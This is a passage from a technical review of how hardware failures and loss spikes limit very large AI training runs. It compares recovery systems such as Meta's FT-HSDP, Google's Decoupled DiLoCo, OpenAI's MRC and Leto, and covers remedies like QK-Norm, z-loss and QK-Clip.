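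At Los Alamos, Schroeder and Gibson found that a system's failure rate was most often high in its first months and then fell steeply. This is awkward for AI companies, which want to start their largest runs as soon as a new cluster is ready.

The failure rate per GPU may also rise as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues reported a rate almost three times as high on 100,000 GPUs as on 32,000. Ignoring an increase of this size hardly matters for a limit of 70 million GPUs, but it would matter a great deal for a limit of a few hundred thousand.

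The calculation also leaves out faults that slow a run without stopping it. Ferrero and colleagues cite evidence that slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average. Suppose each GPU's connection slowed down for that long once every 50,000 hours. A run on 100,000 GPUs would then have at least one slow connection 91% of the time. In synchronous training, one slow connection can hold back all the other GPUs.

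### Do chips fail independently?

Young assumed that failures were independent, although he knew that they often come in groups. One reason is that people can wrongly believe they have fixed the cause. El-Sayed and Schroeder cite a finding that on some Los Alamos systems, a failure was 3.7 times as likely in the week after a network failure as in an average week.

When failures cluster, they may come from a few bad machines that engineers can remove. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 "lemon" servers that kept causing failures, fewer than 2% of the servers in either of their clusters. Detecting them reduced the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%.

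The assumption that GPUs fail independently matters more to Epoch AI's plan for storing checkpoints in GPU memory, which fails if every GPU holding a copy of the same data breaks at once. Epoch AI estimated that a 60-day run on 1,000 GPUs with two copies would lose both once in 533 runs. Its formula gives once in 32,000 runs, so the published figure seems to contain an error that overstates the risk by a factor of 60.

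The risk is much higher if both copies are in the same rack. A thousand GPUs fill about 14 racks of 72. At the rack failure rate that Quirk and colleagues assumed, about two of these racks would fail in 60 days, and any failure that cut a rack's power would erase both copies stored there. Epoch AI anticipated this problem. Engineers can place the copies in different racks and still save to ordinary storage occasionally, so a shared fault would force the run to repeat some work but wouldn't end it.

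Epoch AI's estimate of how much spare hardware a cluster needs also depends on how machines fail and where the spares are. Epoch AI calculated that a million-GPU cluster would lose 20 servers an hour. If each took a day to replace, 480 spare servers, about 0.4% of the total, would be enough. Keeping spares in every rack, as Prometheus does, uses up to 11% of the GPUs. Spares make large clusters more expensive but don't limit their size.

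### Recovery time lowers the limit

Epoch AI's argument is weakest on recovery. Epoch AI attributes the 2.1% loss for Llama 3 to checkpointing and failure recovery, but the formula behind that figure has no term for recovery. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates that loading a checkpoint from storage would take about five minutes, because 128 replicas would each have to read 4,860 gigabytes. Including those five minutes adds about 2.7 percentage points, bringing the total loss to almost 5%.

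The effect on the size limit is much larger. If saves cost nothing, the useful computation from N GPUs is proportional to:

N × e^(−RN/m)

Useful work is greatest when N = m/R. Beyond that point, adding GPUs slows the run, because the extra failures lose more work than the extra GPUs add. With m at 50,000 hours and R at five minutes, the maximum is at 600,000 GPUs, less than 1% of Epoch AI's 70 million. Those 600,000 would do only as much useful work as about 220,000 GPUs that never failed.

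Recovery time also explains why Patel and Nishball were more worried than Epoch AI. They wrote that a 100,000-GPU cluster would spend more time restarting than training unless it could recover from other GPUs' memory. With a link failure every 26 minutes, this would be true only if each restart took at least 18 minutes. Five-minute restarts would take up 17% of the time.

Both analyses recommend recovery from memory. Patel and Nishball reported most leading AI labs already used it, whereas Epoch AI thought only Google had demonstrated it. Copying the data this way takes a second or two, but the system also has to detect the fault, restart the software and reconnect the GPUs.

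These other steps can take longer on bigger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up connections took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. If that time grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, useful computation peaks at about 210,000 GPUs, even if every other step is instant.

Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds only if engineers can make recovery extremely fast or limit it to a small part of the cluster. A synchronous run on a million GPUs with 0.32-second saves would have to recover from each failure in about 8 seconds to spend 90% of its time training. That is less than half the time one training step takes on Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster, so a run of that size can't reach 90% if it restarts every GPU whenever one fails.

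## Tests of systems that keep training through failures

A very large run can avoid this problem by restarting only the broken part while the rest keeps training. Meta and Google have each built a system that does this. Other engineers have tried to prevent faults from interrupting the run at all, or to cut restart time to seconds. The evidence ranges from production training jobs to simulated clusters of more than two million chips.

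### Restarting 100,000 GPUs

Restarting every GPU after each failure cost Meta only 3–5% of the time on 32,000 GPUs. On about 100,000, with a failure every 18 minutes and up to 10 minutes to recover, it would leave only 44% for training. Salpekar and colleagues measured where the 10 minutes went:

| Part of the restart | Time |
|---|---|
| Finding replacement GPUs | Up to 5 minutes, or much less with spares already reserved |
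| Connecting the GPUs to each other | 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs, about 200 seconds on 98,000 |
| Starting PyTorch, loading the checkpoint, health checks | Roughly the same at every size |
| First training step | Several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step |

The first step is slow because the program has to compile code and load its first batches of data. These times are approximate, since some vary a lot and Meta could run each large experiment only once.

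Connection time is the most worrying item because it grows with the size of the cluster. The 200-second figure already reflects Meta's improvements to NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs.

The 44% also depends on the high failure rate. Restarting everything would have left 80% of the time for training if each GPU had failed only as often as in the 32,000-GPU job.

### How FT-HSDP works

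Meta's remedy is Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism, or FT-HSDP. When a GPU breaks, only its data-parallel replica restarts, and the other replicas continue with a slightly smaller batch.

The difficult part is the exchange of gradients between replicas. NCCL needs a fixed list of members when it starts, so removing one normally means reconnecting all the others. It also runs the exchange on the GPUs, which are poorly suited to decisions such as whether an error is serious enough to stop. Meta wrote a replacement in which the server's CPU makes these decisions and the GPU moves the data. In tests with 2 to 16 GPUs, it was about as fast as NCCL.

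Suppose one of 12 replicas fails during step 99. The other 11 wait for its gradients until a 60-second timer runs out, then rebuild the gradient exchange without it. Each remaining replica checks whether all its GPUs had received the complete gradients for that step. If they had, the replica updates its weights and moves on. Otherwise it discards the gradients and repeats the step. Some replicas may therefore get a step ahead of others, and those behind catch up the same way a restarted replica does.

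To catch up, every replica first reports which step it will train next. If the healthy replicas are about to train step 120, the returning one copies their weights and optimizer state from the end of step 119. It does this while they are working on step 120, so it has no gradient of its own to contribute and sends zero:

g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₁ + 0

All 12 replicas receive this total and apply it to the same weights, so they are identical again at the start of step 121. Each returning GPU copies its share of the model state from a GPU in another replica, over a separate network from the one that carries training traffic. The copying usually takes less time than a training step, so the healthy replicas don't normally have to wait.

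A cluster divided into more replicas loses less when one fails. But each replica must hold the whole model, so smaller replicas leave less free memory on every GPU. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

Meta's engineers also looked inexpensively for bugs that appear only at scale by running the training software on ordinary processors that imitated 100,000 GPUs before the cluster was ready. Agreeing on which replicas were healthy took 9 seconds per step at first. The engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later took the same time.

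### The 98,000-GPU test

Meta tested FT-HSDP once, briefly, on a model with several trillion weights, using 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s spread over four buildings. Each working GPU did about 450 trillion operations per second before one replica failed, while it was missing, and after it returned. GPUs ran at the same speed without FT-HSDP, so the system does not noticeably slow training when no hardware fails.

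When the engineers killed a replica, training stopped for about three minutes. The timer accounted for 60 seconds and repeating the step for another 20. Software that prevents sudden changes in power use added 45 seconds, and a bug added another 45. When the replica rejoined, one step took two minutes instead of 20 seconds, which added 100 seconds. The whole run lost about 4 minutes and 40 seconds.

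The published figure of three minutes assumes that Meta's fixes for the two 45-second delays work, which would reduce the total to about 3 minutes and 10 seconds. Meta planned to repeat the test when enough GPUs were available.

Salpekar and colleagues calculated that FT-HSDP would raise effective training time from 44% to 80%. They assumed a failure every 18 minutes and 10 minutes to bring a replica back. For 3 of those 18 minutes nothing runs, for 7 minutes 11 of the 12 replicas run, and for 8 minutes they all do:

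(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

Their paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12. That would give 68%, so it must be a misprint. Using the delay they measured instead of the one they expected after the fixes gives a lower result:

(8 + 5.33 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 72%

The test supports the 72% figure, but 80% is a projection. Both rely on a calculation, because Meta killed one replica instead of running the cluster through hours of natural failures. The assumed repair time of 10 minutes may be too long, since 8,192 GPUs connect much faster than 98,000. But halving it would add only about two percentage points, because most of the loss comes from time when nothing runs.

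With random failures, ordinary restarts would reach up to 57% instead of 44%, so FT-HSDP's improvement is smaller than in the published comparison, though still large.

### Does losing replicas harm the model?

Meta could not afford to train a full-size model twice to see whether missing replicas made it worse, so it used 256 GPUs to train smaller models that apply about 3 billion of their weights to each token. It trained each model on 500 billion tokens and started killing replicas after the first 200 billion.

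In the harshest version, three replicas dropped out at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. Progress fluctuated while they were missing. By the end, Salpekar and colleagues could not distinguish these models from models trained without failures, either by training loss or by held-out tests of code, reasoning, math and general text. Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of healthy replicas reduced the fluctuations. With 11 of 12 replicas running, this lowers the rate by about 4%.

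Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that a result on 256 GPUs may not hold on 100,000, but there is good reason to expect that it will. The surviving replicas still start each step from identical weights and average their gradients as usual, so the main change is a smaller batch. In the full-size run, a replica would be missing for about 30 steps at a time, far fewer than 4,000.

### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

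In FT-HSDP, the healthy replicas still wait for each other at every step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by dividing a cluster into "learners", each of which trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. The copies diverge, so a central program called the syncer repeatedly reconciles them. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips.

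The system splits the weights into 24 fragments and synchronizes one of them at each step, so each fragment's turn comes every 24 steps. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that respond and calculates how far they have moved, on average, since the last exchange. In the simplest version:

Δ = Σ aₘ (w_shared − wₘ) / Σ aₘ

Here w_shared is the fragment as the syncer last sent it out, wₘ is learner m's current version, and aₘ determines how much that learner counts. The syncer treats Δ as a gradient, uses it to update the shared fragment, and sends the result to the learners, which have kept training in the meantime.

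The value of aₘ is the number of tokens the learner has processed multiplied by its tokens per step. A learner that lost half its chips and processed half as many tokens in the same number of steps would count a quarter as much as the others, and a dead learner does not count at all.

Google tested the system with simulated failures. Its software generated random failures for imaginary clusters of 150,000 to 2.4 million chips, while the real training ran on about a thousand. When an imaginary chip failed, the software dropped the group of chips that contained it and reduced the real batch in proportion. The table shows the calculated goodput:

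| Set-up | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One synchronous run that restarts fully | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| One synchronous run that continues without the failed group | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

Eight decoupled learners on a total of 1.2 million chips have the same goodput as one synchronous run on 150,000, because each learner is a synchronous run on an eighth of the chips. Decoupling therefore makes the failure problem eight times smaller but doesn't remove it.

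The simulated chips were much less reliable than real ones. Google assumed that each chip failed once a year, or every 8,760 hours, whereas Llama 3 and Prometheus ran for about 50,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. At Google's assumed rate, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. At Llama 3's rate, a cluster would need almost 7 million GPUs to have failures that often.

By the same conversion, the 150,000-chip column represents roughly 860,000 GPUs. At that size, a single synchronous run that can drop a failed group already has 88% goodput, which makes decoupling look less necessary. But Google assumed that regrouping the chips takes tens of seconds regardless of cluster size. If it takes longer on a bigger cluster, as connecting GPUs did at Meta, decoupling becomes more valuable.

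Douillard and colleagues also checked the quality of the finished models. They trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens while simulating the failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster. It averaged 69.8% on text tests and 58.6% on image tests, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for a model trained synchronously without failures. The results were similarly close for a model that uses 2.8 billion of its weights for each token.

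Another test shows why goodput isn't enough to judge a system like this. Eight learners trained a small model on two kinds of Google chip that ran at different speeds:

| Rule for the syncer | Goodput | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all 8 learners | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| Continue as soon as 1 responds | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| Continue after 1 responds and a short wait | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

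Without the short wait, every chip was busy all the time but the model was much worse. The syncer usually received data from only one learner at a time, so it hardly combined the copies. The wait fixes this without reducing goodput, because the learners keep training during it.

Systems that tolerate losing learners can also add them during a run. Google simulated a run that had twice as many chips available for half of its computation. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the original time. Ordinary data-parallel training gained nothing from the extra chips and took 102%, because moving the model to them and exchanging gradients over long distances took more time than the chips saved.

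The largest model in Google's tests had 9 billion weights, hundreds of times fewer than the model in Meta's test. The learners' copies of the model also drift apart, so Google's evidence about quality is harder to extend to frontier models than Meta's.

### Networks that work around broken links

Some failures need not stop any replica. The usual network protocol for AI training, RoCE, sends all of a connection's data along a single path. When a packet goes missing, the sender has to resend everything from that point on. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026) explains that this makes training highly vulnerable to broken links.

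OpenAI and Microsoft developed a replacement, Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), with AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in the two companies' largest training clusters. MRC spreads the packets of each connection over 100 or more paths. Every packet carries the memory address where it belongs, so packets can arrive in any order. If a packet goes missing, the sender stops using its path within tens of microseconds and resends only that packet by another route. The sender tests the abandoned path in the background and uses it again once it works.

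The clusters also have several separate networks, called planes. A network card that handles 800 gigabits per second normally has one link to one switch. An MRC card splits that bandwidth into eight links of 100 gigabits or four of 200, each leading to a different plane. With eight planes, a server that loses one link keeps seven-eighths of the card's bandwidth instead of dropping out of the job.

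This design is also cheaper, needing three-fifths as many switches and two-thirds as many optical parts as a three-layer network. Its links are slower, so each switch can connect eight times as many. Two layers of switches can therefore serve about 131,000 GPUs, compared with about 65,000 for a conventional three-layer network.

OpenAI has used MRC to train its recent frontier models. During one run on about 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical part made four links drop repeatedly for a minute, three of which led to servers in the job. Training slowed by about 25% during that minute and then returned to full speed. The run lost the equivalent of 15 seconds of training, whereas a restart would probably have taken minutes.

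A run on about 75,000 GPUs continued through four switch reboots. One of the switches had stopped forwarding data although it still appeared to be working. About a quarter of the connections lost packets, and training slowed briefly until those connections switched to other paths. The reboot itself had no visible effect. Links between switches failed so often, and with so little effect, that OpenAI made repairing them a low priority.

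These observations come from real runs, and Araujo and colleagues had no large cluster on which to compare MRC directly with RoCE. MRC also has a weak point, because the links from each card share one optical module. If that module fails, the server loses all of that card's links and the job stops.

MRC probably prevents only a small share of interruptions. Even if it had prevented every stop from switches, cables and communication timeouts in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, the average time between stops would have risen by about 17%. But MRC also prevents network slowdowns, which don't appear in counts of interruptions.

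MRC also depends on having many alternative paths. Some newer data centers connect chips directly by optical links, which leaves fewer routes between them. Ding, Pradeep and Singh (2026), in *OMRC*, found that MRC works less well there. When a link failed for 40 seconds during training, moving the affected traffic to other circuits made training 5.3% faster than with MRC alone.

### Recovering on the same GPU

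Many failures stop the training program but leave the GPU usable. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large jobs. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the share was 73%. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites both figures as the reason for building a system that recovers from such failures without moving to another server or loading a checkpoint.

When a program dies, the operating system normally frees its memory, and the model's weights are lost. Leto gives ownership of that memory to a small separate program, so the weights survive. A second copy of the training program waits on the same GPU with its connections already set up. When the first copy dies, the second takes over the existing weights and continues training.

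A failure could happen halfway through an update, leaving some weights new and others old. Leto therefore updates the weights in small chunks and keeps the old version of the current chunk until the new one is complete. It also stores extra data in the server's main memory so it can reconstruct damaged parts of the GPU's memory. When Kim and colleagues killed the program during updates and erased parts of the weights, the training loss afterwards exactly matched that of a run without failures. These protections made each training step 0.6% longer.

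Kim and colleagues tested Leto on clusters of 6 and 72 A100s, with one failure every 10 minutes. Leto recovered in 6 to 19 seconds, between 3.6 and 6.5 times as fast as the best alternative for each model. For a model with 49 billion weights, recovery time fell from 88 seconds to 16, and effective training time rose from 80.5% to 94.2%. Leto saved most of the time by not repeating work done since the last checkpoint.

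All the failures in that comparison were ones Leto can fix. When a GPU really breaks, Leto falls back on an ordinary checkpoint. In another test, it gained 3.5 percentage points when a third of failures were fixable and lost 0.8 points when none were. If 22.7% were fixable, as at ByteDance, the gain would be about two points.

Kim and colleagues also simulated clusters of up to 131,072 GPUs. With a fixable failure every 10 minutes, Leto kept effective training time at 95–96%, compared with 83–85% for the best alternative. The alternative's result seems optimistic because it means losing only about 100 seconds per failure, and Meta needed twice as long just to connect 98,000 GPUs. Leto sets up connections before a failure, so it might have a larger advantage on a real cluster that size, but nobody has tested it on more than 72 GPUs.

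### Finding the fault automatically

A system has to identify a faulty server before it can replace it. If a job hangs, Meta's diagnosis tool follows the chain of waiting exchanges back to the one holding up the others, then looks for the GPU that never joined it or stopped partway through. If a job is only slow, the GPU causing the delay is usually the one that spends the least time in exchanges, because it arrives last and never has to wait. The analysis takes less than 5 seconds, even on more than 32,000 GPUs.

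In the 2.2% of Meta's tests where the tool didn't name the right server, it gave a short list that included that server. All the injected faults caused hangs, and the jobs ran on only hundreds of GPUs, so the tool could be less accurate for other faults or larger jobs. FT-HSDP did not yet use the tool in the 98,000-GPU test. If the tool could replace the 60-second timer and detect a failure in 10 to 25 seconds, effective training time would rise by another three or four percentage points.

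AI agents might help with faults that such tools can't trace. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that searches a job's logs for the first error, which may be buried under thousands of later ones. A language model then reads about 500 lines around it and classifies the cause as the hardware, the training framework or the user's code. For a suspected GPU fault, the system can run a test, remove the server, find a replacement and restart the job from its last checkpoint.

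Companies already use agents for some of this work, but there are few measurements of how much they help. The most useful comes from *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. In early use, agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes, though engineers still had to confirm the root cause. Shortening a stoppage on 10,000 GPUs by 20 minutes saves about 3,300 GPU-hours.

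The other evidence is weaker. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (February 2026) reports that the company's researchers used early versions of the model to monitor and debug its own training run. AMD's *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* presents five cases in which an agent reached a useful conclusion within minutes. In one, training had slowed because of the model's behavior rather than a hardware fault. AMD, which sells the GPUs involved, chose the cases.

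Microsoft's platform for new accelerators, which *SIGMA* calls AI-driven, cut the time to return a faulty server to service from 116 hours to 12. The platform also tested servers before each job and automated their repair, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from AI.

Agents could save the most time by tracing arithmetic errors, which took Meta's engineers up to several days. None of these accounts includes a measured result for that problem.

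### Do failures limit the size of a run?

A rough answer comes from the limit m/R, the GPU-hours per failure divided by the hours that each failure stops the whole run. The table uses two failure rates, the one Meta found on 100,000 GPUs and one close to Prometheus's:

| Method | Time the whole run stops per failure | Largest useful run at 30,000 GPU-hours per failure | Largest useful run at 50,000 GPU-hours per failure |
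|---|---|---|---|
| Restart everything | 10 minutes | 180,000 GPUs | 300,000 GPUs |
| FT-HSDP as tested | 4 minutes 40 seconds | 390,000 GPUs | 640,000 GPUs |
| FT-HSDP after the fixes | 3 minutes 10 seconds | 570,000 GPUs | 950,000 GPUs |

These numbers are optimistic because they rest on the assumption that the delays don't grow with the cluster. A run at its limit would also waste almost two-thirds of its time, so companies would stop adding GPUs well before then.

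For any given recovery method, failures limit the size of a run, but engineers have raised the limit each time a cluster has approached it. Prometheus also lets healthy replicas continue training when others fail, and its goodput has stayed above 85%, though that figure may exclude spare GPUs. Decoupled DiLoCo could make the limit several times higher if its results hold for large models on real clusters.

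So far companies have been able to tolerate the work lost to failures, but they couldn't have made up for it by buying more chips. At Meta's failure rate, a run that restarts everything after each failure can never do more useful work than about 66,000 GPUs that never fail, however many GPUs it uses. FT-HSDP would do more than that with 100,000 GPUs, even with the longer delay in the test.

These systems required scarce engineering effort. Meta had to write its own system for exchanging gradients. The paper on MRC has 50 authors from five companies, and the work included new network cards and a new cluster layout.

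## Experiments on loss spikes

Faster recovery doesn't help much when the loss spikes even though every chip is working, because the restarted run may spike again. In 2021 and 2022, engineers mostly handled loss spikes by trial and error, as Meta's team did while training OPT-175B. Since then, researchers have reproduced some kinds of instability in small models, where they can change one thing at a time, and have found ways to prevent them that take little extra compute.

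### How a spike develops

Many spikes start with values inside the model that slowly grow too large. In an attention layer, the model computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. The attention score of two tokens is the dot product of one's query and the other's key, divided by a constant. A function called softmax then turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into shares that add up to 1:

share of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

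Softmax gives two tokens with scores of 1 and 0 attention shares of 73% and 27%. If the queries and keys both triple in size, the scores become 9 and 0, and the first token gets 99.99%. A small change in the model's weights can then switch the layer's attention from one token to another. The model's output layer has a similar weakness, because it also uses softmax to turn its values for each token in the vocabulary into probabilities.

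Once small changes have large effects, a batch can produce a gradient many times larger than usual, and the Adam optimizer may respond with steps that are too big. For each weight w with gradient g, Adam computes:

m_new = β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

v_new = β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

w_new = w − η × m_new / (√v_new + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square (the variance estimate), η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages early in training, when they contain few gradients. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for weights with small gradients and weights with large ones. But v is computed from past gradients, so it is out of date when gradients suddenly grow.

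Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 0.001 in size and randomly positive or negative. Then m is close to 0, v is 0.000001, and a typical step is about 0.2η. Now the gradient jumps to 0.1 and stays there. With β₁ at 0.9, the steps are:

| Steps since the jump | Step size, β₂ = 0.999 | Step size, β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0η | 0.4η |
| 5 | 5.7η | 0.9η |
| 12 | 6.5η | 1.1η |
| 50 | 4.5η | 1.0η |

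A steady gradient normally produces steps of 1η. With β₂ at 0.999, v adapts so slowly that the steps reach more than six times that size. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, describes a real case in which the software raised the learning rate when the batch grew, while v still reflected the old gradients. The loss spiked for a few steps until v caught up.

An oversized step can move the weights to a region where the gradients are even larger, which leads to more oversized steps. Meanwhile, v grows and the steps shrink again, so the loss often recovers, but sometimes the run diverges.

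Large values are more likely to cause errors in low-precision formats. Between 512 and 1,024, neighboring BF16 numbers are 4 apart. Suppose two tokens have output values of 3 and 5, which softmax turns into 12% and 88%. Adding 600 to both should leave these probabilities unchanged, since softmax depends only on differences. But in BF16, 603 and 605 both round to 604, so each token gets 50%, and the model computes its gradient from the wrong probabilities.

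### PaLM's replay test

While Google was training PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, in 2022, the loss spiked roughly 20 times. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google's engineers returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, including those used just before and during it. The spike did not recur. When they later trained the model on the skipped batches from a different checkpoint, the loss did not spike either.

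This rules out the simplest explanation, that some batches contain text that would make the loss spike at any point in training. The batches caused spikes only in combination with a particular state of the weights and the optimizer. The test doesn't show what was wrong with that state. A faulty chip could also cause a spike that disappears on a second try, although faulty chips are unlikely to explain all 20.

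Skipping batches may only postpone loss spikes. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tried it on small models with high learning rates. Even when they also restored the optimizer's earlier state, the next spike came soon. Ignoring as few as 0.2% of tokens, chosen for their high loss, removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well. Molybog and colleagues also found that skipping batches worked well only early in training.

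### Reproducing instability in small models

Few teams can afford to repeat a run of PaLM's size to test an explanation. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for the same failures in small models by raising the learning rate. They tried rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, whereas the highest rate planned for OPT-175B was 0.00012.

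At high learning rates, small models failed in two ways that engineers had seen in large ones. In some, the attention scores grew until the loss diverged. In others, the output values drifted towards very negative numbers late in training.

The remedies from large models worked too. QK-Norm, which later ended the spikes in Marin's 32-billion-weight model, normalizes queries and keys before the model multiplies them. With QK-Norm, a model with 1.2 billion weights trained successfully even at a rate of 0.3. The remedy for drifting output values was z-loss, which Google had introduced with PaLM. It adds a penalty to the loss:

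penalty = 0.0001 × (ln Z)²

Z is the sum of e^(output value) over the vocabulary. In the two-token example, adding 600 to both values raises the penalty from 0.003 to about 37, while a language model's ordinary loss is around 2. The penalty therefore strongly pushes training to keep the values near zero.

Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a failure. Without QK-Norm, every run in which the largest attention score exceeded 10,000 had diverged. The trend in smaller models suggested that a model with 4.8 billion weights would pass that level at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained a model of that size at that rate, it diverged.

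A confirmed prediction is better evidence than a run diary. But failures at extreme learning rates may have different causes from failures at normal ones, and Wortsman and colleagues mainly studied slow divergence, not sudden spikes that recover. Marin's experience is a good sign that at least the attention result carries over to large runs.

### Where the large gradients come from

Molybog and colleagues at Meta trained models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion weights. The two smallest had no loss spikes, the 65-billion-weight model was moderately unstable, and the largest had many spikes but recovered from most of them within about a dozen steps.

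These runs already had β₂ at 0.95, so a slow variance estimate can't be the whole explanation. Molybog and colleagues blamed ε. In some early layers of the largest model, gradients had shrunk below ε, so the weights there hardly moved. With ε at 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a step of about 0.01η, compared with 0.91η for a gradient of 10⁻⁷.

The rest of the model keeps changing, and eventually a rare batch produces a larger gradient in the early layers. Many weights in a layer that had barely been changing then start receiving nearly full-sized updates at once. Because these updates are all about equally large, they barely follow the direction that would lower the loss. In two spikes that Molybog and colleagues examined, gradients in the early layers jumped one training step before the loss did.

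The timing supports their account, but they had no run of that size with a different optimizer for comparison. They suggested reducing ε, which is difficult with low-precision numbers, or resetting the optimizer when a layer shows the warning pattern. Initial tests of this monitoring in high precision were promising. They also suggested lowering β₁ and β₂ to average over more steps, but lower values shorten the average.

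Wortsman and colleagues later found that gradients also shrank to about the size of ε in their 4.8-billion-weight model. Reducing ε to 10⁻¹⁵ lowered the loss, and raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the run diverge.

Large gradients can also come from the way a model starts out. Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, calculated how much each part of a layer could enlarge the gradient on its way back through the model. For the feed-forward part, the limit is roughly:

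1 + C × σ₁σ₂ / σ_x

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of weights, σ_x is that of the values entering the block, and C grows with the width of the model. The limits multiply from layer to layer, so small values of σ_x are dangerous.

The common initialization makes σ_x very small in the first layers. In a 32-layer model that is 4,096 wide, with feed-forward blocks four times wider, the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) start with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The first block could then enlarge the gradient up to 46 times. The original 2017 Transformer multiplied the embeddings by the square root of the width, here 64, which lowers this limit to 1.7, but later software dropped that step.

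Takase and colleagues tested this on models with 350 million and 1.7 billion weights. The standard version had spikes, and so did one with GLM-130B's remedy, which shrinks the embedding gradients. Scaling or normalizing the embeddings prevented spikes. BLOOM's engineers had also normalized their embeddings, so this experiment supports that change, which was one of many they made at the same time.

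At 13 billion weights and a learning rate of 0.0003, the standard model's loss began rising after about 10,000 steps and the run failed, while the model with scaled embeddings kept improving. The calculation gives only an upper limit and describes the model best at the start of training, so it can't rule out later spikes. Takase and colleagues recommended adding other safeguards, such as z-loss.

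### QK-Clip

*Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training a model with 1.04 trillion weights using a new optimizer, Muon. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, whereas Muon adjusts the update to a whole matrix of weights so that it is about equally strong in every direction. Models learn more from the same data with Muon than with Adam, but their attention scores explode more often. In a test model with 53 billion weights, the largest scores quickly passed 1,000.

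Moonshot couldn't use QK-Norm because its attention design never builds the complete keys when the finished model runs, so its engineers developed QK-Clip instead. After each training step, QK-Clip checks the largest score S in every attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in each layer). If S is above a limit τ, it multiplies that head's query and key weights by √(τ/S).

The score depends on the product of the query and key weights, so it is multiplied by τ/S, the limit divided by the largest score. With a limit of 100 and a largest score of 400, both sets of weights halve and the score falls to 100. All the heads share one part of the keys. The software leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching query weights by the full τ/S.

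Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its largest attention scores rose to the limit of 100, then settled below it after about 30% of the run. According to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese summary of the Kimi K2 report, 12.7% of the attention heads needed clipping at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none did afterwards. Moonshot also reported that QK-Clip did not make models worse in smaller tests.

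Moonshot didn't train a second Kimi K2 without QK-Clip, so it's unclear how many spikes the method prevented. High attention scores also aren't always harmful. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model. Further training with three optimizers changed the maximum score by no more than 1%, but this was short fine-tuning, which strains a model much less than training from scratch.

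*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a fast version of QK-Clip in Nvidia's training software, so other teams can now use the method without writing it themselves. But QK-Clip doesn't suit every model unchanged. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model in which several query heads share one set of keys. In early tests, clipping shrank the shared keys faster than training could restore them, until the key weights approached zero. The engineers had to change how the method divides the shrinking between queries and keys.

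### Failures late in training

Chen and colleagues studied a failure that wastes more compute, which they call a "time-bomb" spike. They trained models with 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times as many as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Some runs looked normal for most of training, but then the loss began to rise and never recovered.

In the last layer, the gradients for all the tokens in the vocabulary add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the average output value. Adam divides each gradient by its own √v, so its steps generally don't add up to zero. If three tokens have steady gradients of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, Adam turns them into steps of about η, η and −η (before the minus sign in the update), which add up to about η. Over a long run, the average output value can drift far from zero. This drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 it causes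 rounding errors like the one with 603 and 605.

To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues changed only the precision of the last layer in models with 28 million weights and repeated each run with five random seeds. Models that used BF16 throughout that layer failed first. Models that stored the layer's weights in 32 bits but multiplied in BF16, as large runs usually do, failed later. Models that used 32 bits throughout stayed stable.

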